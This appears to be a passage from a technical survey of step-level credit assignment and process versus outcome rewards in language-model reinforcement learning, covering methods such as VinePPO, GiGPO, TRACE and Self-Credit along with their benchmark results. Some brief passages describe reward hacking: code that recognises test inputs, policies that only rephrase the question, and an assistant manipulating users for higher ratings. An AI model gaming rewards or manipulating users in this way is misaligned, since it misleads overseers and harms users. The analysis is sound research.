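Here $\mu$ is the prover and $\alpha$ sets the weight of its credit. If the prover were the policy itself, the extra term would be useless. An ordinary policy-gradient update already follows the policy's own advantages, so adding them again would only make the update larger.

A very strong prover is no better, since it can succeed after a bad step as easily as after a good one. One family of provers samples $K$ solutions from a policy and succeeds if any is right, so a policy with success rate $p$ becomes a prover with success rate $1-(1-p)^K$. The table shows the difference between such provers' success rates after a good step and after a bad one on two made-up problems.

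| Prover | Easier problem: 50% success after the good step, 20% after the bad one | Harder problem: 5% after the good step, 1% after the bad one |
|---|---|---|
| One solution | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Best of 4 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Best of 32 | Less than 0.001 | 0.53 |

The best of 32 gives a large difference on the harder problem and almost none on the easier one. When Setlur and colleagues used these scores to guide a search for solutions, the best of 4 worked better than the best of 2 or the best of 32. In a toy task where a policy had to produce a hidden sequence of symbols, only provers of intermediate strength helped.

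For reinforcement learning, they trained a model to predict the prover's credits, so they did not need to generate fresh continuations for every step. With Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters on competition mathematics, adding these credits raised accuracy by more than 6% over an outcome reward alone and matched its accuracy with a fifth to a sixth of the samples. This saving does not count the continuations used to train the predictor. The best prover for both models was the original 2-billion-parameter one, which the models soon outperformed, so the benefit does not come from imitating a better policy.

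The method gives a step credit for the progress it makes, so a step that changes nothing gets no credit. If the reward is instead the prover's chance of success, a strong prover makes the reward high even after a step that only restates the question. Setlur and colleagues found that training with this reward produced policies that did nothing except rephrase the question.

Over a whole solution, the prover's credits also add up to the final result minus a starting estimate. If each step were credited with its own prover credit and all later ones, the prover's estimates would act as potentials and would not change which step looked best. Setlur and colleagues count only the credit for the step itself, so the prover's estimates can change which step looks best. As a result, a step can also earn credit while lowering the policy's own chance of success. Suppose a step begins a proof that the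 prover can finish but the policy can't, so the prover's chance of success rises by 0.3 while the policy's falls by 0.05. With $\alpha = 1$, the step gets a net credit of +0.25. Their theorem accordingly guarantees more improvement when the prover's credits differ widely between possible steps, and less when they conflict with the policy's own advantages.

### Step rewards from a model's probabilities

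A reward model can learn to score whole answers in a form that splits automatically into scores for tokens. Its score for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is the logarithm of a ratio between the probabilities that two language models give to the answer:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

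The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ stays fixed. Training adjusts $\pi_\phi$ until the total score predicts whether answers are right. Each term in the sum then serves as the reward for one token. If $\beta = 1$, a token with probability 0.3 under $\pi_\phi$ and 0.2 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ gets a reward of about +0.41, and one with probabilities 0.1 and 0.2 gets about −0.69.

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) attributes these implicit process rewards to a 2024 paper by Yuan and colleagues. The 2025 method PRIME uses them during reinforcement learning and keeps updating the reward model with the final results of new attempts. It needs no step labels or continuations, only the probabilities from two models. Zhang describes a related result by Rafailov and colleagues for models trained on preferences between answers. In these models, the log ratio for a token measures how good that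 choice was, apart from a term that depends only on the text before the token.

The labels constrain only the totals, so errors in the token scores can cancel out undetected. The lemma of Jia and colleagues gives little protection against this, because in text only one route leads to each state. The token scores may still be useful, because a large network tends to apply what it has learned from one text to similar ones, but the form of the reward doesn't guarantee that the scores are right.

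### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

In some tasks, several attempts pass through the same state without any restarting. GiGPO, a method by Feng and colleagues from 2025, collects all the steps that the attempts in a group took from an identical state. It gives each step the discounted final result of its attempt and compares these results within the collection:

$$A^S(s,a) = \frac{R^S(s,a) - \mathrm{mean}_s}{\mathrm{std}_s}$$

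Suppose four attempts reach the same kitchen. Two open the fridge and both succeed, while two check the sofa and one of them succeeds. Without discounting, the results are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the advantages are +0.58 for each success and −1.73 for the failure. The average advantage is +0.58 for opening the fridge and −0.58 for checking the sofa. GiGPO adds each step's advantage to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt. It needs no value network and no extra attempts.

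This works well on ALFWorld, where the rooms and objects are limited and states often repeat. The table gives success rates or accuracy in percent. The ALFWorld rows are figures from the GiGPO paper, as reported in Chen and colleagues' paper on VETTA. Chen and colleagues measured the results for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, themselves. BrowseComp-Plus is a benchmark of research questions to be answered from a fixed collection of documents. Its rows come from Tao and colleagues for the 4B and 30B models, and from Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, for the 8B and 32B models.

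| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| Sokoban with a sparse reward, 3B | 28.7 | 63.8 |
| Sokoban with a dense reward, 3B | 60.9 | 47.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 4B | 30.0 | 27.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 30B | 36.4 | 33.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 8B | 27.7 | 26.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus, 32B | 33.3 | 38.2 |

GiGPO did worse than GRPO in three of the four comparisons on BrowseComp-Plus, probably because search agents write different queries and read different pages, so they seldom return to the same state. When only one step starts from a given state, GiGPO has no other step to compare it with, and its step-level advantage is zero.

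A second weakness is that GiGPO still judges a step by how its own attempt ended. If an agent picks up the right cup and later breaks it, picking it up gets the blame. Cheng and colleagues, who measured how many useful steps failed attempts contain, merge all the attempts into one map of states and moves. A step earns credit for reaching a state from which any attempt found a short way to the goal:

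$$R^G(s,a,s') = r_{\text{succ}}\; \omega^{\,d(s') + c(s,a)}$$

Here $d(s')$ is the cost of the lowest-cost known route from the new state to the goal, $c(s,a)$ is the cost of the step itself, and $\omega$ is a number below 1. With a cost of 1 per step, a success reward of 1 and $\omega = 0.9$, a move to a state three steps from the goal gets 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, and a move to a state seven steps away gets about 0.43. Picking up the cup therefore gets credit if the agent held the cup in another attempt and finished quickly. Better moves are guaranteed to score higher only if the same action always has the same effect. When outcomes are partly random, the lowest-cost known route may be one that worked once but would usually fail.

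### Long episodes with tools

The agents in TRACE answer research questions by searching, opening documents and finding passages, with up to 60 tool turns per attempt. Continuations from every turn would cost too much, so Tao and colleagues measure instead whether a turn made the right answer easier to predict. After each turn, a frozen copy of the original model calculates the average log-probability $\bar\ell_k$ of the right answer, given everything in the attempt so far. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar\ell_k + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant, and the credit for the next turn is

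$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

Because of the ratio, the same absolute gain earns more credit near the answer. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, moving $-\bar\ell$ from 5.1 to 5.0 earns about 0.02, while moving it from 0.2 to 0.1 earns about 0.41. The sum of the credits depends only on the first and last gaps, so an agent can't earn more by adding useless turns.

A search often returns only a link, and the gap closes when the agent opens the page on a later turn. TRACE therefore averages the credits of three successive turns, with later ones counting for less. It also adds part of the final result near the end of an attempt. With these changes, the credits no longer add up exactly. On BrowseComp-Plus, TRACE scored 35.6 with a 4-billion-parameter model and 42.6 with a 30-billion-parameter one, compared with 30.0 and 36.4 for GRPO. Each figure comes from one training run. With the longest look-ahead,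 the smaller model fell to 28.9, worse than with no turn credit.

TRACE needs only one extra pass of the frozen model over each attempt, but it requires a short answer that the designer already knows. It can't score a software repair, because many different repairs are correct. The frozen model's predictions also measure progress only indirectly. An agent could conceivably make the right answer more predictable by mentioning many candidates in its queries, without finding any evidence for the right one.

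Self-Credit uses the agent's own judgement of which turns mattered. When an attempt becomes too long for the model's context, the agent writes a summary and cites the turns that supplied its key evidence. The algorithm then compares the cited turns across attempts at the same question, matching searches that retrieved largely the same documents. A turn's advantage is the advantage of its attempt multiplied by a weight:

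- If at least two successful attempts cite a turn and no failed attempt does, the weight in successful attempts is largest.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite it, the turn gets no extra credit.
- If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful one does, its penalty can increase.

An agent that cited every turn would gain little, because turns that appear in both successful and failed attempts lose their bonus. On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Credit scored 40.6% with an 8-billion-parameter model and 47.0% with a 32-billion-parameter model, while the best other method scored 32.1% and 41.4%. Yin and colleagues averaged three runs but tested on only 83 questions, so the gaps amount to about seven questions for the smaller model and five for the larger. The smaller model's score fell to 28.9% without the comparison across attempts, and to 32.5% when random citations replaced the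 agent's own.

The weights are never negative, so every turn in a successful attempt gets positive credit. Self-Credit could give the second step of the opening example less credit than the others, but not −0.3.

VETTA returns to learned values, with one value for each turn and another for each token. Simply adding the two advantages would count the quality of the turn twice. VETTA therefore subtracts the average token advantage within the turn:

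$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\left(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \overline{A^{\text{tok}}_k}\right)$$

Suppose a turn has an advantage of +0.2 and its three tokens have advantages of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. With $\alpha = 1$, subtracting the tokens' average of 0.1 from each and adding the turn's advantage gives them +0.4, +0.2 and 0, which still average +0.2. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, subtracting the tokens' average raised the success rate from 55.0% to 72.8%.

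Chen and colleagues also shrank the value network, keeping only the first two of its 28 layers. This cut the time spent on it by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and gave higher success rates than the full network. On ALFWorld, VETTA reached a success rate of 91.9% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 86.1% for GiGPO. With 7 billion parameters, it reached 95.5%, compared with 94.3% for a method that learns values only for turns. They repeated the evaluation with three random seeds but did not repeat the training, so chance differences between training runs could explain the smaller gap.

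### When the data cannot settle a step's credit

A step's credit depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and records of what did happen may not be enough to determine it. Zhang proves that a record of text histories, actions and results can fail to show even whether a step's credit is positive or negative, however many attempts it contains.

Suppose a server's cache is stale in half of all attempts. A status light shows the coding assistant whether it is, but the text record leaves the light out. The assistant restarts the server whenever the cache is stale and leaves it alone otherwise, and it always passes. There are at least two possible explanations:

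- A stale cache makes the repair fail unless the assistant restarts the server, and an unnecessary restart does no harm. Always restarting would succeed every time and never restarting only half the time, so restarting has an average effect of +0.5.
- A stale cache is harmless, but restarting with a fresh cache breaks the program. Never restarting would succeed every time and always restarting only half the time, so the effect is −0.5.

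In both cases the record contains the same text, with a restart in half the attempts and a pass in all of them, so no method that uses only this record can distinguish the two cases. More attempts won't help, because the assistant never tries the action that would reveal the difference.

If the designer can restore the exact state before the step, run the original action and an alternative from there, and continue both runs with the same policy, the average difference in results is an unbiased measure of the step's effect. Zhang stresses that this effect depends on which alternative the designer chose and which policy finished the attempt. For example, a restart may look useful compared with doing nothing but wasteful compared with clearing the cache.

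Restoring the state exactly is difficult even for pure text, because feeding the same words back into a model can give slightly different results from resuming its original internal state. Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical branches to see how much they differ. If their success rates vary by 0.1, a credit of +0.05 from a single comparison is weak evidence that the step helped.

Among the methods above, VinePPO comes closest to this standard, because a mathematics solution has no outside environment to restore. GiGPO compares steps from states that look identical, which is sound only if the state description omits nothing important. Value networks, provers and TRACE's frozen model predict an action's effect rather than measure it. These predictions can still improve training, as TRACE's results suggest, but a better-trained agent does not prove that any particular turn received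 the correct credit.

### Flaws in the final reward

Even perfect credit assignment keeps the flaws of the final reward. If the third step in the opening example were a line of code that recognises the test inputs, it would still get +0.7. VinePPO would identify that line especially clearly, because almost every continuation after it would pass. It would therefore reinforce the line faster than GRPO, which spreads the credit over the whole attempt.

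Kazemnejad and colleagues say that VinePPO optimises a given reward rather than designing a new one. Setlur and colleagues argue that step rewards should promote the final result, even when this means rewarding a repetitive or incorrect step, because such steps can help a model find the answer. A wrong answer key would give TRACE misleading rewards at every turn. The same flaw can return when an overseer approves steps because of the results they lead to.

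Anything the final reward leaves out is also missing from the shares. If the test suite checks only whether the program works, a turn that makes the code easier to read gets no credit unless it also helps the assistant pass.

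## Do models rewarded for each step reason differently?

If the reward depends only on the final answer, a model whose two mistakes cancel out gets the same reward as a model that makes none. Rewarding sound steps as well might lead the model to make fewer such mistakes and find the right answer more often. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly on mathematics and logic problems, because a program can check the answers and a person or program can check the steps.

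### Right answers with a wrong step

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They counted wrong final answers automatically. For each main method, people also read 200 solutions that had reached the right answer. The trace error rate is the share of these with at least one wrong step. It leaves out solutions with wrong answers because the automatic check already catches them.

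In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model has to work out how many masks he uses every two days. It correctly calculated six masks a day, then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", doubled the six and got the right answer, 12. The researchers picked this as an example of a bad trace, and it shows that a trace error can be a garbled sentence in an otherwise correct calculation.

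The most outcome-based method started from a model given only five worked examples. The model wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, then learned to imitate those that reached the right answer. The more process-based methods first trained the model to imitate human-written solutions, which show every step.

Some methods also used a reward model. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from final answers to predict whether a solution will be correct. The process reward model (PRM) learned from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first serious mistake. At test time, the trained model generated 96 solutions, and the researchers picked one by majority vote or by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores.

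| Training | How the solution was picked | Wrong final answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| ORM scores | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions, then final answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) |
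| Human solutions, then final answers | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Human solutions, then ORM scores | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions, then PRM scores | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

With majority voting, models trained on final answers and models trained to imitate human solutions had nearly the same error rate, 23.5% and 22.3% respectively. Supplying a final answer takes only 1 to 4 tokens per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution.

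The trace errors differed more. Without human solutions, the best model trained directly on final answers had a wrong step in 12.4% of its right answers, compared with 3.8% for the model trained with PRM scores. Out of 100 problems, the first model would get about 83 right, 10 of them with a wrong step. The second would get about 87 right, 3 with a wrong step.

The ranges in the table reflect disagreement between the two raters who judged each solution. The lower figure counts only solutions in which both found a wrong step, and the upper figure counts those in which at least one did. These were about 4 and 46 solutions out of 200 for the 12.4% model, and about 1 and 14 for the 3.8% model. The process-based model did better by either standard, but the difference is about three solutions when both raters had to find a wrong step.

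### Where the improvement came from

The comparison between trace errors of 12.4% and 3.8% mixes the effect of step rewards with that of human solutions, because only the 3.8% model had learned from human solutions before reinforcement learning. When Uesato and colleagues gave the model human solutions first, then trained it on final answers and let an ORM pick among its solutions, the trace error was 3.7%. Rewarding steps during reinforcement learning did not measurably improve on that. Uesato and colleagues write in their summary that every model trained directly on final answers had a high trace error, at least 12.4%, but this overlooks the 3.7% in their own table.

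Picking solutions with a reward model also greatly reduced trace error. The model that reached 3.7% with an ORM had a trace error of 12.1% with a majority vote, so a low trace error is partly due to the scorer that filters the model's solutions.

A model can even reach a fairly low trace error without step labels or a collection of human solutions. Training the model on solutions that the ORM rated highly, instead of on all solutions with the right answer, cut the trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. The ORM was trained only on final answers, yet it gave higher scores to solutions with sound steps.

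To see why, the researchers compared the ORM's scores with human judgements of 913 steps. The scores agreed with the step judgements 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels used to train the ORM only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a wrong step is easier for the ORM than working out the answer. The drop in trace error supports this, since a scorer that checked only the final answer could not tell apart two solutions with the correct answer.

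Part of the gap between 85% and 77% may have a simpler cause. Suppose a five-step solution goes wrong at step 4. The human labels mark the first three steps as correct, but the final-answer label marks all five as wrong. An ORM scoring only the first three steps has no access to the later mistake, so if it gives them a good score, that score matches the human labels but not the final-answer label it was trained on.

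Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, Uesato and colleagues treated each step as its own episode in the PRM training. The model wrote 96 candidates for the next step, the algorithm kept the one with the highest PRM score, and the solution continued from there. The model later learned to imitate the kept steps. A step therefore got no credit for later steps, whereas the per-step version of GRPO adds up the scores of all the steps that follow. The labels reflected what came later in only one case, when a step counted as a serious mistake because nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it, so a harmless step that made no progress could still score well.

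This short-sighted training did about as well as training on ORM scores for whole solutions, with 12.9% wrong answers compared with 12.7%. When each model wrote one solution, choosing the most likely token each time, the PRM-trained model did slightly worse, with 34.4% wrong answers compared with 31.2%. The comparison can't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two methods also had different horizons. The PRM also started from the ORM's parameters, so it had already learned from final answers.

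Models with sounder steps also benefited more from being allowed to decline problems. When the system could skip the 30% of problems with the lowest scores, errors fell to about a fifth of their original level for models trained on human solutions, but only to about a third for the model trained on final answers alone. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence more accurately when the steps are reliable, though they did not test this explanation.

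### Picking a good solution and learning to write one

The PRM in that experiment had few labels to learn from. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions, but did not use them to train the model that wrote the solutions. One fixed model, built on GPT-4, wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The paper then compared how often different scorers picked a solution with the right answer.

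The PRM picked a right answer for 78.2% of the problems, the ORM for 72.4% and a majority vote for 69.6%. The PRM's lead grew as the number of solutions to choose from increased. It also did best on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9% to the ORM's 63.8%. The ORM did worse than a majority vote on all three of the Advanced Placement exams.

Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions only on their final answers, so these figures don't show how many contained a wrong step. The two scorers also learned from different data. The ORM trained on about ten times as many solutions, while the PRM trained mostly on wrong solutions that an earlier PRM had rated highly.

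A smaller experiment made the comparison fairer. The researchers used their large PRM as a stand-in for human labellers and trained small scorers on identical sets of solutions, with three kinds of label:

- whether each step was right, up to the first mistake, according to the large PRM
- whether the whole solution was sound, according to the large PRM
- whether the final answer was right

Step labels produced the best scorer at every amount of data, even though the test counted only final answers. Labeling whole solutions with the large PRM came second, noticeably ahead of labeling them by final answer. Both give one label per solution, so the gap between them shows the harm from solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. Labeling these solutions correct trains the scorer to give bad steps high scores. Step labels do better still because they mark where a wrong solution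 first goes wrong.

Lightman and colleagues found that step feedback clearly improved final answers compared with outcome feedback, while Uesato and colleagues did not. Lightman and colleagues believe the amount of step feedback explains the difference. In their small experiment, a little step feedback worked about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and step feedback worked better when both covered the same number of solutions. Their large PRM learned from about 48 times as many labelled solutions as Uesato and colleagues' PRM. Their problems were also harder, and knowing that a solution contains an error somewhere is less informative when most solutions do.

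A scorer that picks well from a fixed set of solutions may still be a poor reward for training, because the scorer is only a proxy and the policy's solutions change as it trains. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) used step rewards in reinforcement learning and found that they raised accuracy on the easy GSM8K problems but lowered it on the harder MATH problems. Training on a PRM's scores can also collapse. Lightman and colleagues' result is therefore evidence about feedback for scorers, and only indirect evidence about policies.

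### Rewards for matching a known solution

A program can reward steps without a PRM if it has a reference solution. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) used this method in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* to train a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which a program can check.) Their process reward was the share of a solution's steps that matched a calculation in the reference, with a penalty if the solution was more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise. They trained separate models on each reward and on three mixtures of the two.

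| Weight on process reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 63.7% |
| 0.9 | 61.1% |
| 0.5 | 57.4% |
| 0.1 | 49.3% |
| 0 | 53.8% |

The process reward beat the outcome reward by about ten percentage points. The algorithm was basic GRPO, so the share of matching steps became one score for the whole solution. The process reward changed what that score measured, but the gain can't come from earlier rewards or more precise credit for each step.

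A likely reason is that partial credit distinguishes between failed attempts. When all five attempts in a group fail, the outcome reward gives GRPO no signal, but with the process reward, an attempt that got three of four calculations right still scores higher than one that got none. The last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the final answer, so the process reward also partly measured the outcome.

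The process-trained model was more accurate, but its reasoning was worse. Palandye and colleagues checked solutions to 45 test questions for contradictions, unsupported jumps and other faults. Only 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were valid, compared with 40% of the outcome-trained model's. Their length also differed from the reference by an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 3.6. In the abstract, Palandye and colleagues claim the opposite on both points, but their results table clearly shows these figures. A weight of 0.9 on the process reward and 0.1 on the outcome reward gave the highest share of valid solutions, 60%, and an average length difference of 3.5 steps.

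The extra length may come from the way the reward counts steps. Suppose a reference has four steps, and the model gets three right and one wrong, for a score of 0.75. If a repeated step counts as a match, writing two of the right steps again raises the score to 5/6, or 0.83, while staying within the length limit. The model would then earn more by repeating steps, like the agent that circled back to a milestone.

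These differences are uncertain. The 22% and 40% correspond to 10 and 18 solutions, a gap of about two standard errors. GPT-4o, another language model, did part of the error analysis. A third of the 45 questions needed six or more steps, compared with 11% of the full test set, so the sample may exaggerate problems with long solutions. The researchers attribute the poor result at a weight of 0.1 to a conflict between the two rewards, but they trained each model only once, so chance variation between training runs could also explain it.

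In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, a study of training data, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) also varied the weight on process as a side experiment. They trained a 107-million-parameter model from scratch on stories about families and objects that change hands. In one kind of task, the model follows an object forward through the story. In another, the story leaves out an event or an initial fact, and the model has to work backwards to recover it. Because a program generated the stories, every intermediate state was known.

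Their reward for a right answer was

$$R = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) A$$

where $A$ is 1 for the right answer and $P$ is 1 only if the entire written reasoning matches the reference. A wrong answer always scored 0, however good the reasoning. The process part therefore did nothing except separate right answers with matching reasoning from right answers without it.

For example, Arthur gives a coin to Mason, who lends it to Helen. She returns it, and Mason sells it to Amber. A model can answer that Amber now owns the coin from the last sentence alone, even if it has misunderstood the loan. That answer gets the full reward at $\lambda = 0$, but 0.2 at the researchers' usual setting of $\lambda = 0.8$.

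With $\lambda = 0$, reinforcement learning made the model worse at recovering missing events under both mixtures of training data tested. A weight of 0.2 on process reversed the loss. Gains on following objects forward were highest at 0.8. On two other kinds of task, which involved family relationships, gains were positive but varied with no clear pattern above 0.2.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain why such a small weight was enough. Suppose all six attempts in a group reach the right answer, but only three have matching reasoning. The rewards are 1 and 0.8 at $\lambda = 0.2$, and 1 and 0.2 at $\lambda = 0.8$. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both cases, as they would be for any positive weight. The weight of 0.1 in Palandye and colleagues' experiment was therefore not a minor adjustment, since step matches alone decided the advantages whenever all five answers were right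 or all five were wrong.

Zhu and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if both the answer and the reasoning matched. A model trained at $\lambda = 0$ may therefore have found as many right answers as before while its written reasoning drifted from the reference format. The result is good evidence that an outcome reward can let the reasoning deteriorate, but weaker evidence that it makes the answers worse. Zhu and colleagues also trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters, but only with the usual weight of 0.8, so they did not test whether larger models need the process reward less.

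### What Q-learning learns from each reward

Researchers can say exactly what a model learns about each step when the problem is simple enough to analyse mathematically. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the usual language model architecture, to find paths through a network of 100 nodes. The model reads a starting node and a target and writes the nodes of a path between them. A path is valid if the network has a link for every move.

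One of their algorithms was Q-learning, which gives each possible move a score and adjusts it toward the immediate reward plus the best score available afterwards. For a fixed target, let $f(j,k)$ be the score for moving from node $j$ to node $k$, and let $M(k)$ be the highest score of any move from $k$. When the scores stop changing,

$$f(j,k) = r(j,k) + M(k)$$

The outcome reward was 1 when the model reached the target by a fully valid path, and 0 otherwise. A move from $j$ to any node $k$ except the target earns no immediate reward, so its score is $f(j,k) = M(k)$, the highest score of any move from $k$, whether or not the network links $j$ to $k$. One of the moves from $k$ leads to $k'$ and has the score $M(k')$, so $M(k)$ is at least as large as $M(k')$. Because this holds for every pair of non-target nodes, all these values must be equal, and the model ends up giving every move except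 the final one the same score. In the experiment, its accuracy fell to nearly zero.

The process reward gave 1 for reaching the target and subtracted 1 for every move between nodes that aren't linked. Suppose the agent is at A and must reach D. The network links A to B and C, and B to D. C and another node, E, are dead ends.

| Move from A | Link exists? | Can reach D from there? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
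| To B | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| To C | Yes | No | 0 |
| To D directly | No | Already there | 0 |
| To E | No | No | −1 |

C scores 0 because the agent's best move from there is to jump to D without a link, which brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1. Wang and colleagues proved that the scores approach these values if the agent keeps trying every move. The model's scores then reflect both which links exist and which nodes lead to the target.

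The outcome reward fails here because the scores depend only on the current node and the target, so they can't reflect whether the path already contains an invalid move. If the state included this, an invalid move would lead to a state from which no reward is possible, and the move's score would fall to 0. The same change to the state turned Ren and Xie's pass-or-fail score into a sum of step rewards. A larger model might keep track of earlier mistakes, but Wang and colleagues found that their trained transformer mostly used the current node and the target.

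Another algorithm, a basic policy gradient, reached 100% accuracy on the training problems with only the outcome reward, which was 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise. The researchers proved that this training is equivalent to imitating the valid paths that the model has just generated. Uesato and colleagues' training on final answers also made the model imitate its own successes, but they checked only the final number, so the model could also learn to imitate wrong steps. The path checker checks every move and rejects any path with a bad step.

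During policy-gradient training, the model gradually stopped using alternative routes and eventually produced only one path for each pair of nodes, after which its accuracy on new pairs declined. A penalty for moving too far from the original model preserved more routes but lowered training accuracy. Q-learning with the process reward kept a variety of valid paths because it gives the same score to every move that can lead to the target. It was also clearly more accurate on new pairs. But this comparison changes both the algorithm and the reward, so it can't show that step rewards alone caused the better result.

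### How often wrong reasoning succeeds

Whether an outcome reward improves reasoning depends largely on how often bad reasoning leads to the right answer. Suppose 60% of a model's solutions are sound, and 90% of those reach the right answer. The other 40% contain a wrong step, and the table shows what happens when these succeed at different rates.

| Success rate with a wrong step | Share of right answers with a wrong step | Advantage of sound solutions | Advantage of solutions with a wrong step |
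|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | +0.34 | −0.51 |
| 50% | 27% | +0.16 | −0.24 |
| 95% | 41% | −0.02 | +0.03 |

The first row resembles a word problem whose answer could be any whole number. Wrong steps seldom lead to the right answer, so rewarding the answer also discourages bad reasoning. The second row resembles a yes-or-no question, where a guess is right half the time. Outcome training still favours sound reasoning, but the signal is weaker, and many more of the correct answers it rewards come from reasoning that contains mistakes. In the third row, the wrong step raises the chance of a correct answer, so training makes that step more likely.

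Uesato and colleagues expect mathematics to be closer to the first row than most other tasks. Their contrasting example is an assistant that manipulates its users to get higher satisfaction ratings. An ORM for that task would learn to predict high ratings after manipulation, so it would no longer resemble a careful judge of steps. Their finding that ORMs imitate step judgements may therefore not hold where the difference between the two kinds of feedback matters most. Lightman and colleagues suggest that MATH may have more right answers with wrong reasoning than other domains, which would make checking final answers look worse than it should. An outcome reward's performance on one set of problems is thus a poor guide to its performance on another.

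Step rewards also look more reliable on checkable tasks than they would elsewhere. Even there, a reward for matching the steps of a reference solution can discourage correct reasoning. Suppose a problem asks for the cost of 4 red pens and 5 blue pens at $3 each. The reference solution adds 4 and 5 to get 9, then multiplies by 3 to get 27. A student who calculates 12 for the red pens, 15 for the blue pens and 27 in total is also correct, but only the 27 matches the reference. When a problem has many good solutions, such a reward partly measures how closely the model follows the reference method.

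Partial credit may help small models more than stronger ones, because small models fail more often and so have more to gain from a reward that distinguishes between failures. Uesato and colleagues' 2022 model was much larger than the ones trained in 2025 and 2026, but it also failed often, getting 41.5% of GSM8K wrong before fine-tuning, even with a majority vote. The size of the gains in these experiments is therefore a poor guide to how much a current reasoning model would gain from partial credit when trained on hard problems.

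All of these experiments evaluate the reasoning a model writes down. As Uesato and colleagues point out, much of the computation happens inside the model and may not match the text. A step reward can make the written solution easier to follow without changing how the model found the answer. Wang and colleagues came closest to examining the computation itself in the planning experiment, where they could compare the learned scores with the real links in the network. Most tasks have no such map, including those of an agent that works with tools, where even an expert may not know which step should come next.

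## What do agents learn over many turns when only the end is rewarded?

A few agent tasks do have exact scores for single steps. In the small game FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid of ice to reach a goal without falling into a hole. Every move has a fixed effect, so a program can calculate each move's value. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, used this game and a coding task to find out which steps improve when training rewards only the end of an episode. (They are a different team from the Zhu and colleagues who trained models on stories.) The trained agents completed more tasks, mainly because they recovered better from mistakes. In ordinary situations, their single steps were slightly worse than before training.

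### Comparing steps from the same state

It is hard to judge single steps by comparing whole attempts, because a better agent soon reaches different states. Zhu and colleagues therefore collected states from the middle of attempts, half from the original model and half from the trained one, and gave both models each state with the same history. Each model proposed 16 next actions per state, and the scores of those actions were averaged. The main comparison used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, before and after training with GRPO.

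In FrozenLake, the score for a move is the return the agent would get if it played perfectly afterwards, with a discount factor of 0.95. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, a move that leaves the agent three moves from the goal scores 0.95³, or about 0.86, and a move in the wrong direction that leaves the agent five moves away scores about 0.77. A move scores 0 if it lands the agent in a hole or leaves too few turns to reach the goal.

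In the coding task, DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, reads the unit test results and revises the program, for up to ten turns. Each turn's score is the share of tests the program passes.

| | FrozenLake | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| States from ordinary attempts in which the trained model's steps scored higher | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States just after an error in which the trained model's steps scored higher | 65.7% | 67.3% |
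| Success rate from the error states, original model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success rate from the error states, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The researchers created the errors themselves. In FrozenLake they made a random move that took the agent farther from the goal, and in the coding task a smaller model damaged the program so that it passed fewer tests. They describe these states as proxies, and an agent may find its own mistakes harder to spot. But the advantage also appeared with real mistakes on BFCL, a benchmark that tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. Given 191 attempts that contained a failed call, the trained model corrected the call on its next action in 79 (41.4%) and the original model in 52 (27.2%).

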